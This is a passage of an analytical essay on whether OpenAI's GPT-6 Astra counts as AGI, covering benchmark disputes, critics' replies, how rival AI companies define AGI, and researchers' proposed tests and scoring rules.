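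Investors did not react as if the economy was about to change. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who thought traders were responding to OpenAI having the best model for the first time in about a year. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor signal of AGI, since competition could keep AI companies' profits low even if their technology succeeded.

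Halperin would look at real interest rates, the return that lenders earn after inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who expected growth of 10 per cent would push real rates to about 10 per cent. Rates are far below that, and Astra barely moved them. Halperin also has a reputation at stake, because in 2023 he co-wrote a widely read analysis arguing that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades. His measure suits economic definitions of AGI better than cognitive ones, because a machine could reason as well as a person for years before businesses used it enough to change a country's growth rate.

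### The scores

The score that attracted the most attention was 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features.

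The difference comes from what the model can remember. A game takes many turns, spread over separate requests to the model. With the standard software, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, so it has to rediscover any rule it didn't record. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent through the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result without the adapter.

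Either score could be the right one for judging AGI. The score with the adapter may be appropriate because people remember their last move without taking notes, any developer can use the adapter's features, and the Charter definition refers to "systems", which could include supporting software as well as a model. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with different settings, but readers could easily miss that Sol's score came from the standard software. When both models used that software, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

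With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but acknowledged that it no longer did.

Astra did less well on tests closer to office work. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of complex professional tasks, compared with Sol's 53.6 per cent. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, it scored 41.4 per cent, compared with Sol's 18.1 per cent. OpenAI's tables include no human scores for either test, so they don't show whether Astra outperforms people. The percentages also depend on who runs the test. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 69 per cent on its own version of AutomationBench.

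GDPval, OpenAI's own measure of economically valuable work, is the benchmark closest to the Charter definition, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left it out. Artificial Analysis tested Astra on an adapted version with tasks from 44 occupations and rated it about 45 Elo points below Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Astra's work would win about 44 per cent of head-to-head comparisons with Sol's. Astra took roughly half as many steps per task as Sol, which may have hurt its results. It gained about 90 points on another test, built around projects lasting several weeks.

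OpenAI may have left GDPval out because the result was weak, but there is no direct evidence of this. The omission matters more for Brockman's claim, because he was president of a company that defines AGI by economically valuable work, and he announced the AGI era without including the company's own measure of that work.

OpenAI also changed some of the published scores after the launch. Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered figures, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the data company Snorkel AI, offered a more innocent explanation, that teams are often still settling the model version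 and test settings in the last hours before a release. None of the changes was large enough to affect whether Astra is AGI.

### The replies

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considered Astra a major advance but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games in its benchmark have fixed rules and clear goals, which real life often lacks. The foundation has some interest in this conclusion, since it is planning its next benchmark, which would be harder to justify if AGI had arrived. But it had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so its caution predates Astra.

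The AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities they covered. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of OpenAI's other systems. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

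The warning is weaker under OpenAI's Charter, because the plural "systems" in its definition might cover the two models together. The society runs the AGI conference and a journal on the subject, so it stands to gain if researchers rather than chief executives decide when AGI has arrived. The Edinburgh anatomists took a similar position on phrenology.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and described the post as an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus preferred a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had proposed treating success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough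 for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours.

Forrester, a technology research and advisory company, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop a definition based on a well-educated adult, yet some of his ten tasks looked more like tests of superintelligence. The objection is fair for the screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could write, but weaker for the film and the video game.

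Marcus asked publicly whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Marcus also has a stake, mostly his reputation. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to AGI by themselves, and in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) he described them as useful mainly as a foundation for something better. If Astra were AGI, he would have been wrong about the main claim of his career as a critic. That does not answer his complaint, since Huang had not defined AGI.

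Information Age asked two Australian academics about the announcement. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but his standard requires a machine to have no such gaps, while the Charter requires it only to be better than humans at most valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because the term has no stable definition. That is a better reason to withhold judgement than to answer no. Her field would benefit if companies had to evaluate their models more carefully, although that interest is tiny compared with Nvidia's.

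### Three years of statements about AGI

Altman has criticised the term for almost as long as he has been predicting AGI. Early in 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity". By December 2024 Altman thought it would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less" (Heath, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*). In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). That summer he called it "not a super-useful term", and Goldman (2025) found in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that others in the industry had also stopped talking about it.

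In December 2025, Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs (both quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). In July, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reported him as saying that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold.

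| Date | Speaker | Position | AGI terms in the Microsoft contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | AGI is a future benefit to humanity | OpenAI's board declares AGI; "Sufficient AGI" test added in January |
| December 2024 | Altman | Near, but less important than people think | Same |
| January 2025 | Altman | OpenAI knows how to build it, but the term is sloppy | Same |
| Summer 2025 | Altman | The term is not very useful | Same, while Microsoft presses to remove the clause |
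| December 2025 | Altman | May already have passed | Expert panel must verify a declaration |
| Early 2026 | Altman | Basically built, then not literally | Same |
| July 2026 | Altman | Very close | None |
| 1 September 2026 | Altman | Poorly defined | None |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman | Here, in his personal opinion | None |

### Did the end of the clause change what OpenAI said?

Under the clause, a verified declaration of AGI before April 2026 would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. If that saving had driven these statements, OpenAI should have been most eager to announce AGI then. Brockman did not say AGI had arrived until later, when saying so could no longer save the company money.

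The clause may instead have made executives careful about claiming AGI. While it was in force, anyone at OpenAI who said AGI had arrived would have had to explain why the company wasn't declaring it. Saying so could also have angered Microsoft and helped Musk's lawyers. Altman's retraction to Forbes fits this explanation, and Brockman brought up the absence of a trigger when reporters asked about a formal declaration.

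The end of the clause probably made it safer for Brockman to say what he did, but it does not explain why he said it in September. The clause had not stopped such talk before, since Altman said that AGI might have "whooshed by" while the expert panel was still part of the contract. In July, after the clause had ended, Altman still put AGI in the future. Brockman also called AGI "spiritual", the word Altman had used to withdraw his claim, even though there was no longer a contract to worry about.

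Astra explains the timing better. In July Altman placed GPT-5.6 just below the threshold, and in September Brockman placed its successor above it, which is consistent with a vague but fairly steady standard. Aidan Clark, who worked on Astra, told reporters that it was a bigger advance on Sol than Sol had been on earlier models (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Outside measurements were less consistent. Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the version of Artificial Analysis's general index in use at the launch, but Astra led by six points after the company revised the index to include harder tasks.

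The model's improvement also doesn't explain why Brockman chose the word "AGI". He told reporters that computer use was a particularly important part of what was new, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, writes that he saw it as a possible start of the AGI era. Computer use makes a model much more useful, but neither the Charter nor the usual definitions treat it as the threshold for general intelligence.

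OpenAI's planned stock-market listing gave its executives a reason to impress investors, but also a reason to be careful, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements made before a listing. Brockman's wording suited the company's position because he stated a personal opinion without defining AGI, which is hard to prove false. The evidence that the listing influenced his wording is only circumstantial, though, and Altman's dismissal of the term that same week doesn't fit well with an effort to promote a share sale.

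Launch publicity is a simpler explanation. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced new models that week, and Axios and VentureBeat both put a phrase from Brockman's closing line in their headlines. Siegler thought OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term, and that this would distract from the real progress and feed a public backlash against AI. OpenAI left the word out of its own launch post, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But by leaving the claim to Brockman, the company got the headlines without making a formal claim that others could test. Publicity, together with a model good enough to make the claim believable, probably explains more of the announcement than the end of the clause does.

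None of these interests explains why Altman and Brockman spoke so differently. They ran the same company, knew the same model and stood to gain from the same launch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, differed from both. On the day of Huang's post, he published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns in AI development to become common. A slowdown would reduce OpenAI's sales, so his essay went against his own interest more clearly than anything his colleagues said about AGI.

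## How rival companies define or avoid AGI

OpenAI's main rivals have not adopted its Charter definition. Google DeepMind uses the term AGI and has tried to make it measurable, Anthropic's chief executive prefers "powerful AI", and Meta and Microsoft now talk about "superintelligence". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call companies' definitions "political instruments" that legitimise their business models. Aguilera Briones thinks the laboratories have "calibrated" their definitions to their own roadmaps. If they are right, an outsider should be able to guess what a company sells from how it describes its goal.

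### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

The DeepMind paper *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviews nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should judge what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it handles. It should include cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A system's abilities should count even if nobody has deployed it. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life. Finally, a definition should have several stages instead of a single threshold, and the paper sets these out in a grid.

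| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
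| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate writers. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which put it at level 1 overall.

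OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released three years later, is clearly at least Emerging but is harder to place precisely. Its results on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are good evidence that it can learn new skills, but without human scores for its tests of office work, nobody can give it a percentile. The rating also depends on how reliable the work has to be. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, Astra could work independently for 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. The grid does not specify a success rate, so one assessor could rate Astra Competent while another left it at Emerging.

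Meredith Ringel Morris, the paper's lead author, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that people appreciated having "a very practical, empirical definition". The definition is not yet practical enough to use, because the paper proposes no benchmark. It doesn't specify which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, though it predicts that the share will be very high but probably below 100 per cent. The scale for breadth is also crude, since a system can only be narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality.

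Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on the grid. They put Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI at Emerging, and OpenAI's Charter definition at Exceptional. Placing OpenAI's definition that high makes a rival's target look very distant. It is also debatable, because a system could outperform most workers at most jobs without reaching the 99th percentile.

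In March 2026 DeepMind began to fill in the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. For each faculty, testers would give the system and a large sample of people the same set of many unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then report what share of the people the system beat. They would not average the ten results, so brilliant reasoning would not hide a significant weakness such as learning below the human median.

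Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would amount to AGI, and they show profiles only of hypothetical systems. They leave out speed, values and willingness to take risks, and cover creativity only indirectly. They would test whole systems, including built-in tools, and acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed this dependence.

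The new framework also compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 grid compared them with people skilled at the task. A mediocre programmer would rank low among skilled programmers but near the top of the general sample. The change looks like a lower standard, adopted as DeepMind's models improved, though it may matter less than it seems because the new tasks test faculties such as attention, in which few people have special training. The new framework is stricter about breadth, because it reports a weakness in any one faculty, while the grid required a given level only on most tasks.

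### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it too much like science fiction, according to 虎嗅网. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also complained that the term was imprecise and surrounded by hype. He proposed "powerful AI" instead, which he summarized as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and spend days or weeks on a task on its own. It would have no body but could operate laboratory equipment through a computer, and its owner could run millions of copies at once.

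Amodei's definition includes the number of copies, although that doesn't measure intelligence. He was writing about what AI might do for medicine and the economy, where a million good researchers matter more than one. His definition leaves out most of the faculties DeepMind lists. A system could qualify if its science was good enough, even if it misread social situations or needed far more examples than a person to learn something new.

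Other Anthropic founders describe the goal differently. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, pointing out that Anthropic's model Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Ben Mann prefers "transformative AI", which he would measure with an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer tries out its work and hires it without knowing it is a machine. He would call AI transformative when it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

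The Charter doesn't say how to measure "most" work. Mann's test weights jobs by their wages, which can give a very different answer from counting jobs. Suppose an economy has 80 jobs that pay $30,000 a year and 20 that pay $200,000. The 20 well-paid jobs account for $4 million of the $6.4 million in wages, or 62.5 per cent. An AI that could do only those jobs would be transformative by Mann's test, although it could do just a fifth of the jobs. Weighting by wages suits a company whose models are especially good at programming, because programming pays well.

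### Superintelligence at Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company aimed in the long term to build general intelligence. In June 2025, while offering researchers at rival companies very large pay packages, he set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would know its users well and help them pursue their own goals. He expected people to use it mainly through devices such as smart glasses. He did not propose a way to measure whether a system had reached superintelligence.

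Meta already sold smart glasses, and its plan predated the word. In a January 2024 talk, Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, described an assistant built into smart glasses and argued in his slides that such assistants would need human-level AI (LeCun, 2024). According to Columbia Engineering, he called the goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence" and said Meta had adopted the term internally. Within about eighteen months, Meta's leaders had used three names for what looks like much the same product.

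Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team on 6 November 2025, nine days after a new agreement with OpenAI lifted the ban on Microsoft building AGI on its own. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, write that the old deal had set clear limits on what Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, could do. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) also connected the launch to the new deal. AI hardly changed in those nine days, so the timing is good evidence that the contract affected what Microsoft announced, though it does not show that anyone at Microsoft had changed their mind about what intelligence is.

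*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) says that people often think of AGI as AI that matches humans at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond this. This is a much stricter standard for AGI than the Charter's "most economically valuable work". Suleyman was describing how others use the term, not proposing a definition for the expert panel, but the stricter standard suited Microsoft, which stood to lose money if the panel verified AGI.

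He was less consistent about superintelligence. In an article for Project Syndicate, also called *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he argued for "domain-specific superintelligence". On DeepMind's grid, a system that outperforms everyone in one field is Superhuman Narrow AI, like AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. In that sense, Microsoft could build a superintelligence without building AGI, though Suleyman had described superintelligence as the stage beyond AGI.

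### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both statements.

LeCun thinks people seem general only to themselves, because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve. His favourite example is chess, at which he says humans "suck". Two months later he co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which develops the point. The paper argues that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player in history, is good only by human standards, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer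 particularly difficult. In its account, evolution made people good at what they needed to do to survive, and they mistake those tasks for the full range of possible tasks.

The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. A grid of 20 squares, each black or white, can show 1,048,576 patterns, for example. A rule that sorts the patterns into two groups can put each one in either group, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits. If a learner has seen the correct group for every pattern except one, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the last pattern. If all rules are equally likely, the learner can only guess. It can do better only by assuming that some rules are likelier than others, and those assumptions will hurt it on other problems. A person could learn a rule such as "mostly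 black", but nearly all the rules are arbitrary and can be learned only by memorising about a million answers.

Hassabis accepted that any practical system must specialise to some degree, but he thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with "universal intelligence", a formal concept that involves acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Hassabis regards human brains and the large models behind chatbots as approximate Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On this view, the patternless rules are a weak objection because nobody has any reason to learn them. Most problems people care about have some structure, and brains that evolved for hunting and gathering have coped with a remarkable range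 of them. Hassabis gave the invention of chess, science and the 747 as examples.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered that a person with finite memory, time and attention can still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but Hassabis had largely conceded this. The two sides still disagree, in a way that chess results can't settle, about whether "general" should describe what a learner could do without those limits or what it can do within them.

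Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative to AGI, but the two concepts are closer than the name suggests. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. But they do not define "useful", so someone would still have to decide which tasks matter, as with AGI.

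Both men had a stake in the argument. LeCun co-founded AMI Labs, named after Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build "world models", which predict how physical objects move and what effects actions will have. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported that he was raising $1 billion for it. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that their new goal "points toward" world models but does not require any particular design. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, also rejects the term AGI and says the company does not chase labels. 蕃新聞's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) suggests this may be a way to present AMI Labs as the scientific alternative to its rivals. Hassabis runs a laboratory that has pursued AGI since 2010, and its parent company sells the Gemini models.

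Yet each man has said things that did not help his employer. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records LeCun saying in May 2025, when Meta was spending heavily on large language models, that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling them up. In January 2026 Hassabis gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's, and said it might need one or two more breakthroughs (Fortune, 2026). He and LeCun are fairly close on what current models lack, even though they disagree about the term "AGI".

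### Do companies define AGI by what they sell?

Meta fits this claim best. An outsider who read only Zuckerberg's letter could guess that his company sold consumer apps and smart glasses. Microsoft's "domain-specific" systems would also suit a company that sells software to many industries. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, since accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025). This statement probably did Microsoft little harm, although saying that its product will be less capable than it could be seems to go against its own interest. Business customers want software they can control, and Microsoft was behind the leading laboratories anyway.

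DeepMind fits this pattern less well. Its best-known systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, count as narrow on its own grid, and Morris and colleagues put Google's chatbots on the same low level as ChatGPT. DeepMind could easily have written a more flattering definition by giving more credit for scientific discoveries. Burnell and colleagues also want independent auditors to check both the tests and the results, which would make it harder for DeepMind to grade its own systems. Its definitions do suit a research laboratory in that they give credit for abilities that nobody has yet turned into a product.

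Amodei's definition partly fits Anthropic's business, since the company sells models that write code and work for long periods without help. But he set a very high standard and committed himself to an early date. According to 虎嗅网, he is the only head of a major laboratory to have given an official timetable, with powerful AI arriving in late 2026 or early 2027. An executive who mainly wanted to announce success would have chosen an easier standard or a vaguer date. Amodei has also written a long essay about the dangers of the technology he sells. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi found the essay consistent with his earlier statements. But a warning that a product could be dangerous also implies that it is powerful, so it may attract investors as well as worry them.

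Companies' definitions of AGI may fit their products for reasons other than money. Researchers choose a goal because they think it matters, then build towards it, so their definition and products will match even if money influenced neither. 虎嗅网 points out that all the definitions it compared come from people trying to build AGI, but says this is no conspiracy, because the builders are also the people best qualified to describe it.

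The order of events supports this explanation for Legg and LeCun, but it fits Suleyman less well. Legg was describing AGI in terms of human cognitive tasks before he co-founded DeepMind, and LeCun was using the name Advanced Machine Intelligence at least two years before he named a company after it. In 2023, before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman proposed a goal called "artificial capable intelligence" and a test for it, which gave an AI a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Two years later he was running a superintelligence team at Microsoft, which had just gained the right to build superintelligence. His announcement described the goal mainly by its relationship to people, as AI that would stay controllable and serve humanity.

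## Researchers who propose tests and scores for AGI

Most of the companies' definitions describe a goal but don't explain how to tell whether a system has reached it. Researchers have tried to provide a way to tell, using a set of puzzles, a score out of 100 and a bet between two people who disagree. Others think existing models are already AGI, so no further test is necessary.

### Chollet's puzzles

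In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to the usual way of testing AI, which compares a machine with people at a particular task such as a board game. Skill depends heavily on a system's prior knowledge and training, so its makers can raise its skill as far as they like with enough data or built-in knowledge.

His own definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, corrects for this. In simplified form, his measure divides the difficulty of what a system learned by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, then averages over many tasks. Suppose two systems learn a game of difficulty 10 to the same standard, and both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 3 units of experience and the other needs 98. The first scores 10 ÷ (2 + 3) = 2 and the second scores 10 ÷ (2 + 98) = 0.1, so by this measure the first is 20 times as intelligent.

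Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made from coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An easy rule might be to fill every enclosed gap with yellow. Chollet designed the puzzles to rely on knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with, so that training on the whole internet should help little.

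For several years, AI systems did poorly on the puzzles. According to *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how models solve them, models that reason at length before answering then came close to a perfect score on the first version, which led to two more versions. Aguilera Briones describes the second as made harder for systems that succeeded by using more computation. In 2025 the strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18 per cent on it. By March 2026 models had almost reached the maximum score on that version too, and the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with 135 interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. GPT-6 Astra solved most of them that September.

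The percentage of puzzles a system solves is only a rough guide to intelligence as Chollet defined it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the benchmark, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition because it counts the actions a player needs. But Chollet's measure also covers everything a system learned before the game began, and outsiders know little about how OpenAI built Astra. If the company had trained it on thousands of similar games, that training would explain some of its quick play.

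*PotARCin* returns to the first version instead of making harder puzzles, and tests whether a model that has found a rule can reuse it in closely related cases. Someone who has understood "fill the gap" can do it again on a larger grid, so a model that solves the original but fails the variation probably never learned the rule.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which has thirty-three authors, defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. It lists ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI.

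| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability contains narrower ones. Retrieval, for example, includes 4 points for not making things up, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got none. To test long-term storage, an examiner might ask a model to summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. None of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from long-term memory or speed.

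Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions. Examiners can use the best tests available and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for companies to train models on the questions, but two examiners may give different scores. Examiners also have to decide how much outside help to allow. Companies make up for a model's missing long-term memory by letting it reread very long documents, and reduce its mistakes by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can give a false impression of breadth. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raised a similar problem.

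The theory does not settle how many abilities to count. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with an earlier list of sixteen, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. The older list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but the new list separates them. The split makes sense because a model can know many facts and be unable to add to them. But when every ability counts equally, splitting long-term memory also doubles its weight. If Hendrycks and colleagues counted it as one ability, GPT-5 would score 61.

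The authors had different stakes in the result. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and a score that doubled in two years supports his case for urgency. Gary Marcus, another author, could point to the 43 points still missing. Kevin McGrew helped develop the theory, which gained a prominent new use. No single interest can explain the definition, though people with opposed interests may have agreed easily on a score that suited them all. The paper stresses both the rapid progress and the large remaining gap.

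### Combining the scores

The choice of weights matters a great deal for GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. It usually matters less for people, because their scores on different tests are correlated. The next table applies other rules to the same published scores.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 27 | 57 |
| 20 per cent each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, with the rest shared equally | 39 | 79 |
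| 40 per cent for storing memories, with the rest shared equally | 18 | 38 |
| Lowest score in any ability | 0 | 0 |

An employer who wanted help with office work might reasonably choose the second rule, under which GPT-5 looks most of the way to AGI. Someone who thinks learning from experience is the core of intelligence might choose the third. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory as Hendrycks and colleagues but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, which they exclude because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. The other half covers solving unfamiliar problems and reasoning with numbers, words and images. GPT-5 averages 77.5 per cent on the closest matching scores for that half, but as a chatbot without a body it would get nothing for the sensorimotor half, giving it a total of about 39 per cent.

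At a full 100 points the weights make no difference, because a system can only reach 100 with full marks in everything. But Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this score describes someone who has mastered every ability on the list, not just a person with a degree. Hardly any adult would qualify, so a company or government that used the score would probably set a lower threshold. The rule for combining scores could then determine which systems pass.

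If the threshold is an average of 90 per cent across ten abilities, a system with full marks in nine and zero for storing memories passes with exactly 90, while a system that gets 85 per cent in all ten fails. If the rule instead requires at least 80 per cent in every ability, the second system passes and the first fails.

Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that an ordinary average lets strengths hide disabling weaknesses. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single very low score pulls down the whole result. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30 per cent, its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 (Fourati's figure) to about 54.

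However, the figure of 16 depends heavily on how zeros are handled. The true geometric mean is zero, because a single zero score makes the whole product zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A replacement a thousand times larger, but still tiny, would double GPT-5's result. Fourati's preferred measure averages results under rules ranging from lenient to strict, and gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. Fourati cites GPT-5's similarly low score on the second version of ARC-AGI as support. This is weak evidence, since the two percentages measure different things and later models came close to the maximum score on that version within months.

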